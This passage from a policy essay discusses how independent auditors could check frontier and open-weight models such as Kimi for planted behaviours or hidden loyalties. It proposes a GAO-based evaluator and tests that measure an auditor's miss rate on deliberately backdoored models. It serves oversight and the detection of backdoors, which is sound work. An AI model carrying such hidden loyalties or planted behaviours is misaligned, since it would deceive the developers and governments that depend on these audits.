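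For the most capable closed models, confidential access is more realistic. An auditor could search the data and examine the weights on the developer's machines. The US bodies now able to test frontier models belong to the executive branch, which also buys the models and controls export licences for chips. The Foundation for American Innovation worries that these bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a developer, but less reason to look for loyalty to the president. It wants Congress to place an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a similarly independent body.

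Using independent auditors is sensible, but independence doesn't make an auditor competent. Before relying on an auditor, the government could give it several models, some with known planted behaviours and some without, and count how often it misses a planted behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The auditor should publish its conclusions along with the access and time it had, because finding nothing is weak evidence if it could only ask the model questions.

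An open-weight developer could also give an auditor access to its private training data. If Moonshot did this for Kimi, outsiders could test any of the auditor's claims about the weights, but they still couldn't check its claims about the data.
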